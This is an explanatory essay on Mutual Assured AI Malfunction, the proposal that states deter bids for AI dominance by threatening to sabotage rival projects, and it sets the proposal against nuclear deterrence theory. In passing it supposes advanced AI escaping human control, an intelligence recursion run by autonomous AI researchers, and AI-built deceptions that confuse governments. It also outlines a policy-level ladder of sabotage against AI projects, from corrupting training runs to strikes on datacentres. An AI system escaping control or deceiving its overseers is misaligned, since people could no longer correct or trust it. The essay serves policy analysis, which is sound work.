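# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its reliance on nuclear deterrence

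## What nuclear deterrence requires

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a standoff in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. How much MAIM relies on MAD depends on a few ideas about nuclear weapons, most of which strategists developed in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

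### Punishment, denial and the price of a threat

Deterrence is one state's attempt to dissuade another from an action by making the other state's likely losses from acting larger than its likely gains. Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) distinguishes deterrence, which acts on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do harm.

A state can deter an attack by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. For example, an invader facing a well-defended border will probably fail. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack feasible but threatens harm afterwards, such as the destruction of the attacker's cities. Both terms are still standard and appear in *Grand Strategy* (2025), an explainer from the think tank Defense Priorities. Snyder himself warned against drawing the line too sharply, since an army that blocks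 an invasion also hurts the invader.

Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment have opposite weaknesses, which Yamashita tabulates from Snyder's work in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. A threat of denial is easy to believe, but the damage involved is modest and the attacker can estimate it fairly well in advance. Punishment would cause enormous damage that nobody can calculate with confidence, but the attacker has reason to doubt that it will ever come, because the punisher may hesitate if the other side can punish back.

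Yamashita also reproduces a formula from the political scientist Alexander George that shows how belief and damage trade off. Deterrence is likely to hold when the would-be attacker accepts that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability of retaliation, C the cost to the attacker, R the damage it expects to suffer and B the benefit of attacking. (The attacker collects B only if no retaliation comes.) If retaliation would cost exactly as much as the attack would gain, the attacker must think retaliation more likely than not before it holds back. If retaliation would cost a hundred times the gain, a probability of 1 per cent is just enough. But if p is zero, the left side is zero too, however many warheads stand behind the threat. So a deterrent threat has to be costly to its target and also credible. Nuclear weapons supply the cost almost without effort, and most of nuclear strategy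 is about the credibility.

### Second-strike capability and the disarming strike

In the 1950s many Western writers assumed that a few hydrogen bombs on each side would be enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that Russian aggression would still be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each and the Americans had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, pointed out that Rovere had counted the weapons as they stood before the attack. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the ten bombers were dispersed to ten sites and extremely well sheltered, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the strike aimed at it.

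What deters, on Wohlstetter's account, is "a capability to strike second". Later writers call this second-strike capability: the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must

- operate safely and affordably in peacetime,
- survive the enemy's attack,
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it,
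- reach enemy territory,
- get through the enemy's active defences, and
- destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

The attacker can study all six and put its effort into the weakest. It also chooses the day.

A state without a secure second-strike capability is exposed to a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable its nuclear forces before it can use them. A hypothetical example shows how effective such a strike has to be. State A has 300 warheads, and state B attacks and destroys 98 per cent of them. That would be an overwhelming success in an ordinary battle, but it leaves A with six warheads. Even if half of those fail or are intercepted, B loses three cities.

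B cannot count on luck to destroy all 300 warheads either. If each warhead has an independent 2 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that none escapes is 0.98 to the power of 300, or about 0.2 per cent. To have an even chance of destroying all 300, B would need to destroy each one with a probability of nearly 99.8 per cent. These figures assume that each warhead survives or fails independently of the others. An attack that cut A's leaders off from their launch crews could disable all 300 at once without hitting any of them. That would be a failure at Wohlstetter's third hurdle, which this calculation does not account for.

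Whether losing three cities, or six, is "unacceptable" damage is a matter of judgement. Rovere thought ten bombs would restrain anyone sane. Wohlstetter argued that modest civil defence might keep the damage from ten delivered bombs tolerable, and he compared the harm a few surviving bombers could do with what Russia had already endured. Most people today would side with Rovere about the cities, but Wohlstetter's point about survival holds either way.

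MAD exists when both sides have a secure second-strike capability. A University of Maryland, Baltimore County course page, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance during the Cold War*, dates its start to 1968, after periods of American monopoly, "delicate balance" and American superiority. MAD depends on the damage a state could inflict after absorbing an all-out attack on its forces, which is presumably always less than it could inflict by striking first. Once each side's retaliation would be intolerable to the other, as Alagappa writes, no nuclear state can impose its will on another through total war.

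When only one side's arsenal could survive a first strike, both sides are in danger. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015), a draft paper built around a game-theoretic model, explains why. Suppose State 1 could destroy most of State 2's arsenal by striking first. Once fighting begins, State 1 is tempted to do so. State 2 knows this and would rather launch its weapons than lose them on the ground. State 1 knows that too, which gives it another reason to strike quickly. A nuclear war can therefore start even if neither government wants one, because each expects the other to start it.

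### Retaliation and prevention

A state retaliates after it has been attacked, but it launches a preventive attack before any attack on it, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike.) A threat to retaliate is at least believable, because a state that has just lost its cities has little left to protect by holding back. A rival may reasonably doubt a threat of preventive attack, since the state making it still has everything to lose and would be acting on a forecast.

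The economist Thomas Schelling draws a related distinction in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) between threats that keep an adversary from starting something and threats that make it do something or stop. He calls the second kind "compellent". A driver who parks across a road makes a deterrent threat, because the next driver to come along decides whether to collide. A driver who finds the road already blocked and threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves makes a compellent threat, and has to cause the collision himself. Compellence therefore often means starting the punishment and continuing until the other side gives way, which is much harder than waiting.

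### The threat that leaves something to chance

MAD makes it hard to deter anything short of total war. If all-out retaliation would be suicide, a threat to retaliate over a limited provocation sounds like a bluff. Schelling imagines a European country with a small nuclear force ordering the Soviet Union out of Hungary and threatening terrible damage if it refuses. Moscow would ignore the threat, because the country has no persuasive way to commit itself to a suicidal attack.

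Saying "we might retaliate" does little to make a threat credible, because it leaves the decision open and the opponent can guess that the threatener, given a free choice, will choose to live. Schelling's solution is to put part of the decision outside the threatener's control, which he calls "the threat that leaves something to chance." In a crisis, forces go on alert, people misread signals, officers act on delegated authority, and machines give false alarms, so war can start even though neither government would have chosen it. A state that deliberately enters such a crisis exposes both its opponent and itself to a real risk of catastrophe. That risk can be credible even when a threat to cause catastrophe deliberately is not.

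Schelling illustrates this with a rowing boat. A passenger who says "row, or I'll tip us over and drown us both" will not be believed, but one who starts rocking the boat might convince the others to row. The risk has to be real. A government cannot simply announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as widening a war or bringing in new weapons.

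Limited war therefore has a second function. Each step raises the odds of a general war, in addition to causing direct losses. Schelling compares Western forces in Europe to a graduated series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism. The same reasoning gives brinkmanship an exact meaning. Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery on the way down, with no clear edge where someone could stand and decide whether to jump.

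Threatening a risk of war, rather than certain war, lets a state match the risk to the stakes. If it threatens certain war and the opponent goes ahead anyway, it must either fight or reveal that it was bluffing. If it creates a one-in-twenty chance of war, the odds are still nineteen to one against war when the opponent goes ahead. In terms of George's formula, Schelling accepts a small p and relies on the size of the damage. If the opponent goes ahead and no war follows, that does not show the threat was empty, because the state threatened only a chance of war.

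The threat of slipping into a general war can deter both sides only if such a war would be a disaster for both. If one side could disarm the other and escape retaliation, the threat would frighten mainly the weaker side.

### The stability-instability paradox

Schelling treats smaller conflicts as dangerous because they can escalate to nuclear war. According to the stability-instability paradox, however, each side may feel safer starting a smaller conflict if neither can rationally start an all-out nuclear war. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart stated the idea in 1956. It later became associated with Snyder, who worked through the logic, without using the name, in his essay for Seabury's *Balance of Power* (1965). *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a 2024 analysis, extends the paradox to conflict below the conventional level as well, which would include most forms of sabotage.

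Soviet ground forces in Europe were stronger than NATO's, so NATO relied on the American nuclear threat to make up the difference. That threat lost credibility once Soviet weapons could survive an American strike and reach the United States, a problem that worried NATO for decades. American strategists responded with a policy they called "coupling", which tried to make a war in Europe more likely to escalate into a global nuclear war. Kroenig and Trager observe that this meant deliberately making the nuclear balance less stable, although nobody described it that way.

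Their paper also tests the paradox on pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, counting a pair as stable when each could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. A move from instability to stability is associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a militarized dispute. The direction fits the theory, but the estimated size may be unreliable. The data contain only 46 disputes, ranging from verbal threats of force to war, and being able to reach the other side's capital is a much weaker condition than being able to do so after a disarming strike. The data also end before the most debated case, the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, which followed their 1998 nuclear tests. Scholars still disagree on whether the tests encouraged the war or the two countries fought in spite of them.

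Snyder's logic conflicts with Schelling's. If a small war can become a nuclear one whatever the leaders intend, then limited conflict is never quite safe, and a secure nuclear balance gives states less freedom to fight small wars than the paradox implies. Kroenig and Trager concede that the relationship can even reverse in models where nuclear war arises by chance rather than by decision. A conventionally strong state may then hold back for fear of escalation, which makes conflict more attractive to a weaker one. They think such cases are exceptions. How much freedom the balance gives depends largely on how likely leaders think they are to lose control, which can differ from one crisis to the next.

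### Second-strike forces and artificial intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI's effect on strategic stability depends fundamentally on how confident states are in their second-strike forces. It defines strategic stability as a balance in which no state feels pressure to start or escalate a war unless it deliberately wants one. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, reviews a literature that has grown over the past five years and covers risks ranging from errors in AI-based early warning to the faster pace of war. A government that trusts its submarines and missiles to survive an attack has little reason to hand launch decisions to fast but unreliable software. One that fears losing its arsenal or leadership in the first minutes of a war may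 accept the risk, and Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be tempted to do so. AI could also weaken states' confidence in their forces by helping an enemy track mobile launchers and submarines, though he doubts that tracking alone would make a disarming strike practical. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin because militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. His article also covers only algorithms built for specific tasks, not artificial general intelligence, which is the kind of system the MAIM proposal is about.

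## How sabotage is meant to deter a bid for AI dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a plan for dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. MAIM is the part of the plan that deals with rival great powers. The other parts aim to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

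According to the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether or not the rival kept control of it. A state that sees one coming will therefore act before it is built. AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect, so an attempt to stop one will probably work. A government that wants to race for dominance can foresee this, so it holds back.

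The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI, a state-backed sprint to an unbeatable lead. Hendrycks and colleagues object that such a project would need a huge compound that satellites can see and missiles can reach, and that China would be unlikely to wait for the winner to dictate terms. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks added that Chinese and American AI had become so close by early 2025 that Washington could no longer count on a substantial lead.

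### A threat whether or not the rival keeps control

Suppose state B is close to building superintelligence and state A is not. B could use the system against A if it keeps control of it, and the system would endanger everyone if B loses control. Officials in A may therefore agree that B's project is dangerous even if they disagree about how hard AI is to control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects B to lose control, an outcome it calls "highly likely and the default" if people start fully automated AI research at full speed with the best existing safeguards. It argues that safeguards are unreliable even for current systems, and that nobody can test the later stages of this research at full scale without risking the disaster the test is meant to prevent. It gives no more exact estimate, but the argument doesn't need one, because A also has reason to fear B's success.

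B might control its superintelligence and use it only for medicine, or the system might turn out much weaker than everyone feared. Either outcome would leave A unharmed, but A has to decide whether to sabotage the project before it knows which outcome it will get. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes something like the second outcome in a diagram of how an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence might end. In that scenario, the project keeps control of its AI, never reaches superintelligence and barely shifts the balance of power, but Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

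### Strategic monopoly and subnuclear dominance

How much A should fear B's success depends on how far superintelligence would strengthen B's armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage by whether rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

With subnuclear dominance, B can subdue its rivals, but they keep their nuclear deterrent. The paper's examples of weapons that could do this are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that produce an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A country attacked this way could lose its power grid and nearly lose a conventional war, and still be able to destroy the attacker's cities.

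If B gains a strategic monopoly, its advantage also overturns the nuclear balance and leaves its rivals at its mercy. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that sensors could make the ocean "transparent", leaving submarines nowhere to hide, and that AI could pinpoint every mobile missile launcher. Either would make it harder for a nuclear force to survive a first strike, which was one of Wohlstetter's six hurdles. A missile defence that stopped every retaliatory missile would block the force at a later hurdle. The paper also mentions a machine for generating elaborate deceptions, which could leave a government unsure what was happening and therefore whether to retaliate.

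The paper gives each of these examples only a sentence or so and doesn't say how likely any of them is. It relies more on the general claim that a superintelligence would speed up all military invention, including inventions nobody has thought of. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that anyone who is unworried must be betting that extra intelligence will yield no destabilising breakthroughs. A cautious defence ministry would think this way, but the argument isn't much evidence that such breakthroughs are possible.

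Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would let one state dominate the others. If AI improves at a manageable pace and China stays about six months behind the United States, their estimate at the time, no state gets far enough ahead. China could also steal the leading model, and nuclear powers could harden their forces against AI-enabled attack. Adam Khoja, who is thanked in the MAIM paper for his close involvement in writing it, replied in a comment under the essay. He agreed that the gap between states is what matters, and that states would have less reason for sabotage if everyone were confident the gap would stay small. But a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability if progress accelerates. If research in a state with a six-month lead becomes ten times faster, that state makes five years' worth of progress at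 the earlier pace before its rival reaches the point where the speedup began.

### Intelligence recursion

"Superintelligence Strategy" treats an intelligence recursion as the most important project for states to deter. The term means fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors, and it is meant to replace the older picture of a single machine rewriting itself. In the paper's example, a developer builds one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, then makes 10,000 copies of it, which together work at the pace of a million human researchers.

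*Superintelligence Strategy* supposes that a million times the labour would make AI development only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of development into a year. If the improvements kept compounding, the recursion could become an "intelligence explosion" and end in superintelligence. Even without an explosion, it might put one state far enough ahead to dominate the others.

A government might start a recursion despite the danger because it feared losing the race more. "Superintelligence Strategy" warns that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. It contrasts this with the first atomic test, for which Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who led the Manhattan Project, set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and the calculated risk came out lower.

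No company has reported a recursion so far, but AI now does a good deal of AI research. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). "Leading" means AL4 on a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share at AL4 had been under 1 per cent in February. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, the level that matches the definition of a recursion.

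Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records. It used Claude models, the product being measured, to investigate how staff carried out each task and to rate the level of automation.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, gives a similar picture. OpenAI believes it has built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed a human to step in at least once. OpenAI plans to keep its automated researcher under human supervision, so the 2028 target is not for a recursion in the paper's sense. It also says it does not yet know how to reach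 full self-improvement safely.

On 5 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported the results of a partly independent 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Humans remained in control, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The benchmark scores came from an index that Anthropic maintains, and Anthropic redacted much of the report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one conclusion was that AI can't yet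 make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Research at one leading company has therefore roughly doubled in speed, compared with the tenfold increase in the paper's example. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive on average. Self-reports are unreliable, and the twofold and 12-fold figures cover different periods, but the gap between them suggests that the paper's heavy discount on its million researchers was justified.

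The steady rise also makes it harder to say when a rival should act. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because a developer can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Another comment under their essay, written from the MAIM authors' side, replies that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research would be a recognisable red line. AL5 is easy to define, but a rival would still have to decide what to do about a company where AI leads 60 or 90 per cent of the research. By the time the last human left the process, most of the acceleration might already have happened.

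### Why rivals would not wait

Hendrycks and colleagues expect A to act early because its chance to act may not last, which is the usual motive for a preventive attack. They give two examples from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

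Neither idea led to an attack, and both countries got their weapons. The examples show that serious people consider prevention when a rival is about to gain a powerful new weapon, but not that governments carry it out. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would presumably answer that superintelligence is a greater threat than a first atomic bomb and that an AI project can be stopped by much milder means than a nuclear strike.

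*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that announced the paper, argues that if Beijing were on the verge of a self-improving superintelligence, Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres, whether or not it thought Beijing could control the system. It predicts that Xi Jinping will do the same if the United States gets there first, and so will Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of winning the race himself. Russia's position illustrates that a state can have a strong interest in stopping superintelligence even with little prospect of building it.

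### The escalation ladder

The paper places ways of interfering with a rival's AI project on a five-rung escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts from least to most severe. States use such ladders to predict and signal how a conflict may grow.

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what a project is doing, who works on it and where its weak points are. This does no damage, but it tells a state whether a project is worth stopping and how.
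2. **Covert sabotage.** Attackers steal the model, quietly interfere with its training so that the result disappoints, or make the hardware fail more often. The authors compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** Attackers disrupt a datacentre or the power plant that supplies it, or delete the project's code. The victim can see that somebody has attacked it.
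4. **Physical attack.** A state strikes the datacentre or its power supply with weapons.
5. **Broader hostilities.** A state attacks many datacentres at once or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, from minor sabotage to a missile strike, and urges states to prefer the less escalatory options. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", because disabling a nearby power plant would be enough. Covert sabotage is even more discreet. A developer may never learn of it, because training runs are hard to predict and also go wrong for innocent reasons.

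Secrecy can weaken deterrence, because a government that blames a failed training run on bad luck will try again and learn nothing about its rival's resolve. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that individual attacks may stay hidden, but each side's general readiness to carry them out must be common knowledge. States would also need to agree on the steps of escalation, or at least understand them in the same way, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

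In nuclear strategy terms, most of the ladder is deterrence by denial, because an attack at the second, third or fourth rung stops the project and any other damage is incidental. Threats against non-AI assets, at the fifth rung, are deterrence by punishment. All of these attacks are also preventive, since they come before the rival has used its AI against anyone. The paper's abstract therefore uses the term "preventive sabotage", although the conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response".

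### Why protection is difficult

A's threat can deter B only if B can't protect its project, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it can't. Nobody can currently defend a datacentre above ground against hypersonic missiles, so B would have to build underground. They estimate that this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be hard, and enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction. Once it was finished, hackers and disloyal insiders could still compromise what was inside, and rivals could still threaten targets elsewhere.

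The cost looks less prohibitive than it did in early 2025. The paper puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of US GDP. By the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI datacentres, hardware and networking had reached 1.4 per cent, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of research by Epoch AI. A superpower that believed its survival was at stake could probably find several hundred billion dollars.

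The stronger argument against burying a data center is the time it would take. Epoch AI finds that the largest surface sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If an ordinary site takes 18 months, a buried one would take between four and a half and seven and a half years. The record for power capacity at a single site has been doubling every ten months. Suppose a bunker were designed to match the record when work began, but took three years longer to build than a surface site. If the trend continued, the record would grow by another factor of 12 during those three extra years. Construction may well slow down, which would narrow the gap, but a state that buried its main project would still lose ground in the AI race.

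Protecting against spies is no easier, according to Hendrycks. He told Frazier and colleagues that the American AI industry is "basically an open book". He said a company would need many years to secure itself against a superpower and would lose much of its workforce, because many leading researchers are Chinese nationals and Beijing could put pressure on their relatives at home.

### The size and concentration of AI datacentres

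The argument about vulnerability assumes that a bid for superintelligence needs a few enormous data centers, and the largest have grown much larger since the paper came out. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene has 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

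Epoch AI locates large AI datacentres using commercial satellite images, building permits and company announcements. If a research group can do that, so can any intelligence service. A would-be saboteur would find it much harder to tell whether a datacentre is running an intelligence recursion, because a large datacentre can run many jobs at once and some of them may be ordinary services for customers.

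The industry is less concentrated than its biggest sites suggest. In September 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites, which together held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest is presumably in smaller facilities. A developer that lost its main site could move to others, with some delay. It could also spread one training run over several campuses. Epoch AI describes this as uncommon today, though developers have shown that it works below the largest scale. A saboteur would then have to hit more targets, and an attack on many datacentres is on the top rung of the paper's escalation ladder.

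The targets are also unevenly distributed. Huawei's datacentre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and Alibaba's larger site at Zhangbei has about 12 per cent, by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and may have missed large sites elsewhere. If its figures are roughly right, though, American companies are both much closer to being able to run a large recursion and much more exposed to sabotage. Both countries are vulnerable, but for now the threat would come mostly from China.

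### What the would-be monopolist should expect

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume that competitors will disable its project before it is nearly complete. They offer no formula, but a simple calculation shows how reliable the sabotage has to be. Let C be what the project costs, V the value of succeeding, and q the probability that rivals stop it. If wasting C is the only penalty for failure, the state does better by holding back when

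(1 − q)V < C

If dominance is worth ten times the cost of the project, rivals relying on denial alone must have a better than 90 per cent chance of stopping it to deter the attempt. If it is worth a hundred times the cost, the chance must be better than 99 per cent. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes the prize as control over the whole world, so its value could be very large, and denial would then have to be almost perfect.

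Two features of the argument lower the requirement. First, any one rival can stop the project. If two states each have an independent 70 per cent chance of doing so, the project has only a 9 per cent chance of surviving. Second, the danger of losing control makes the prize less valuable. If a finished superintelligence would escape half the time, V falls by at least half, and in the first example rivals need only an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project. Counting the harm from an escape would lower that figure further. But this danger helps deter a government only if the government believes in it, and one that is racing may have persuaded itself that its engineers are better than everyone else's.

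Sabotage also only buys time, since the victim can rebuild. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts this and expects the standoff to postpone superintelligence, but does not favor a standoff that lasts for decades. The hope is that countries growing richer from ordinary AI will become less hostile to each other, and that a slow recursion can then go ahead under multilateral supervision, with low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits.

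### Prediction and recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction about how states will behave or a recommendation about how they should. The authors have described MAIM differently in different places. According to the paper's abstract, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" that the AI superpowers face. In their TIME op-ed, they expect it to become the default as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China currently thought in these terms.

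Khoja concedes that the paper could have been clearer on this. His descriptive claim is that states can already watch and cripple any rival project that needs a vast concentration of computing power, and would have good reason to do so if the rival were pulling far ahead or seemed likely to lose control. His normative claim is that states should keep AI projects vulnerable even as the technology changes.

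"Superintelligence Strategy" calls MAIM the default. It is right that AI projects are vulnerable, since the biggest datacentres are easy to find and hard to defend. But deterrence also requires the government behind a project to expect sabotage and to hold back because of it. The paper offers no evidence that any government did so in 2025, so its claim about deterrence is a forecast. Hendrycks thinks governments will come to expect sabotage once more leaders join what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", which holds that extremely powerful AI may arrive this decade.

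The normative claim can be true even if the forecast is wrong. Khoja worries that AI development may need less centralised computing in future, or move into secretive and heavily fortified projects. States that value the standoff might therefore agree to keep their computing power in a few known places and leave it unfortified. They could impose some of this on each other without a treaty, for instance by threatening to sabotage any large underground datacentre during its construction.

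Wildeford and Delaney point out that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and rule out the United States using AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an American bid for dominance would most likely end in extreme escalation, in which case the United States would give up much less by accepting MAIM. Which side is right depends partly on whether a determined state could get around the threat of sabotage. Khoja agrees that it could try, by hiding its progress or by dispersing and fortifying its computers. It could also leave them where they are and threaten all-out retaliation against anyone who sabotages them. He calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising.

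## Whether the scheme needs nuclear retaliation behind it

MAIM takes its name from MAD, and its first critics mostly asked whether it shared the features that make MAD work. They found most of those features missing or doubtful. Two defenders of MAIM have since replied that the nuclear comparison was never part of the argument. They are largely right about that, but nuclear weapons still affect what a rival has to fear, how far sabotage can escalate and who can risk carrying it out.

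### Measuring MAIM against MAD

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation likely enough to deter an attack, and check MAIM against each. They judge that MAIM fails four and that the other three are uncertain.

| Condition that makes MAD work | Does MAIM meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack crosses a clear red line | No | AI advances in small steps, with no equivalent of a launch |
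| The victim sees the attack coming | No | States could hide or disperse AI projects, and outsiders may misjudge the ones they can see |
| The victim knows who attacked | No | AI could imitate another country's methods or act with no clear operator |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Unclear | Nobody knows whether future AI attacks could break a country's defences |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Unclear | A developer can rebuild datacentres or move training elsewhere |
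| States rarely lose control of the weapons | Unclear | Advanced AI may find ways to escape human control |
| Both sides understand all of this | No | Governments do not yet operate on MAIM principles |

Some of these points build on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary that three RAND researchers published within days of the MAIM paper.

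The table's comparison is not fully consistent, because the AI counterpart of a nuclear attack changes in the third row. In the first two rows it is a rival's AI project, which other states have to notice and judge. In the third it is an attack carried out with AI. The attribution problem that Wildeford and Delaney describe would matter in a war fought with AI, but it has little to do with stopping an AI project, because a would-be saboteur needs to know whose datacentre it is looking at, and this is usually clear.

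### Conditions for any deterrent threat

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses a more general test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, published the essay in April 2025 in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. Its checklist draws on *Understanding Deterrence*, by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, and would fit almost any deterrent threat. The essay's own illustration is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Deterrence should succeed if

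1. the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line,
2. the deterring state can monitor the line,
3. it can communicate the line clearly,
4. it credibly has the means to carry out its threat,
5. it credibly has the will to do so,
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain, and
7. the rival responds to costs and benefits.

The essay argues that MAIM's main defect is the lack of a clear red line that states can monitor, and that the means of attack are almost as doubtful. Developers watch training runs closely and can go back to the last good copy of a model, so they would lose some progress at most if a rival interfered with a run. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware varies from site to site and belongs to several companies, and an operator who spots an attack in progress can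 turn off the power. It would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with missiles and drones, and because everyone would see such an attack, a rival might doubt that the attacker has the will to launch it.

In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Sabotage slowed both sides down, but the essay's author had yet to see a game in which even missile strikes halted AI development. He concedes that the sample is small. Such games are also better evidence of what their designers and players believe about sabotage than of what sabotage would do.

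The essay is more hopeful that governments respond to costs and benefits. Cautious leaders may refuse a gamble that will probably lose them a huge investment, even if the prize is large enough to make it a good bet on average. But leaders who fear losing the race may take risks they would normally avoid. Private companies also do most of the AI development, and a government may let them continue for fear of hurting its own chances of winning.

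### Prevention instead of retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that September that critics were judging MAIM by the standards of retaliatory deterrence. Under MAD, a state waits until somebody attacks it and then destroys the attacker. Under MAIM, it disrupts an AI project as soon as it sees the project as an imminent threat, so it does not need a force that can absorb a first blow. Nor does the scheme need attribution. A government that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason to hold back, even if it would never find out who did it. The parallel with MAD was "pedagogical", they write, and the closer comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. (They call this preemption, but it is prevention in the strict sense.)

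An earlier op-ed in TIME by the same authors put more weight on the comparison. It predicted a "parallel deterrence dynamic" for AI, just as the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly had eventually given way to the stability of MAD. This treats nuclear history as a reason to expect AI rivalry to stabilize too. If the comparison is only a teaching aid, it no longer supplies that reason, and the case for stability has to rest on facts about AI.

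The core of the argument doesn't depend on nuclear retaliation. Even if neither side has nuclear weapons, a state can fear a rival's AI project and have the means to wreck it, and the rival can know this.

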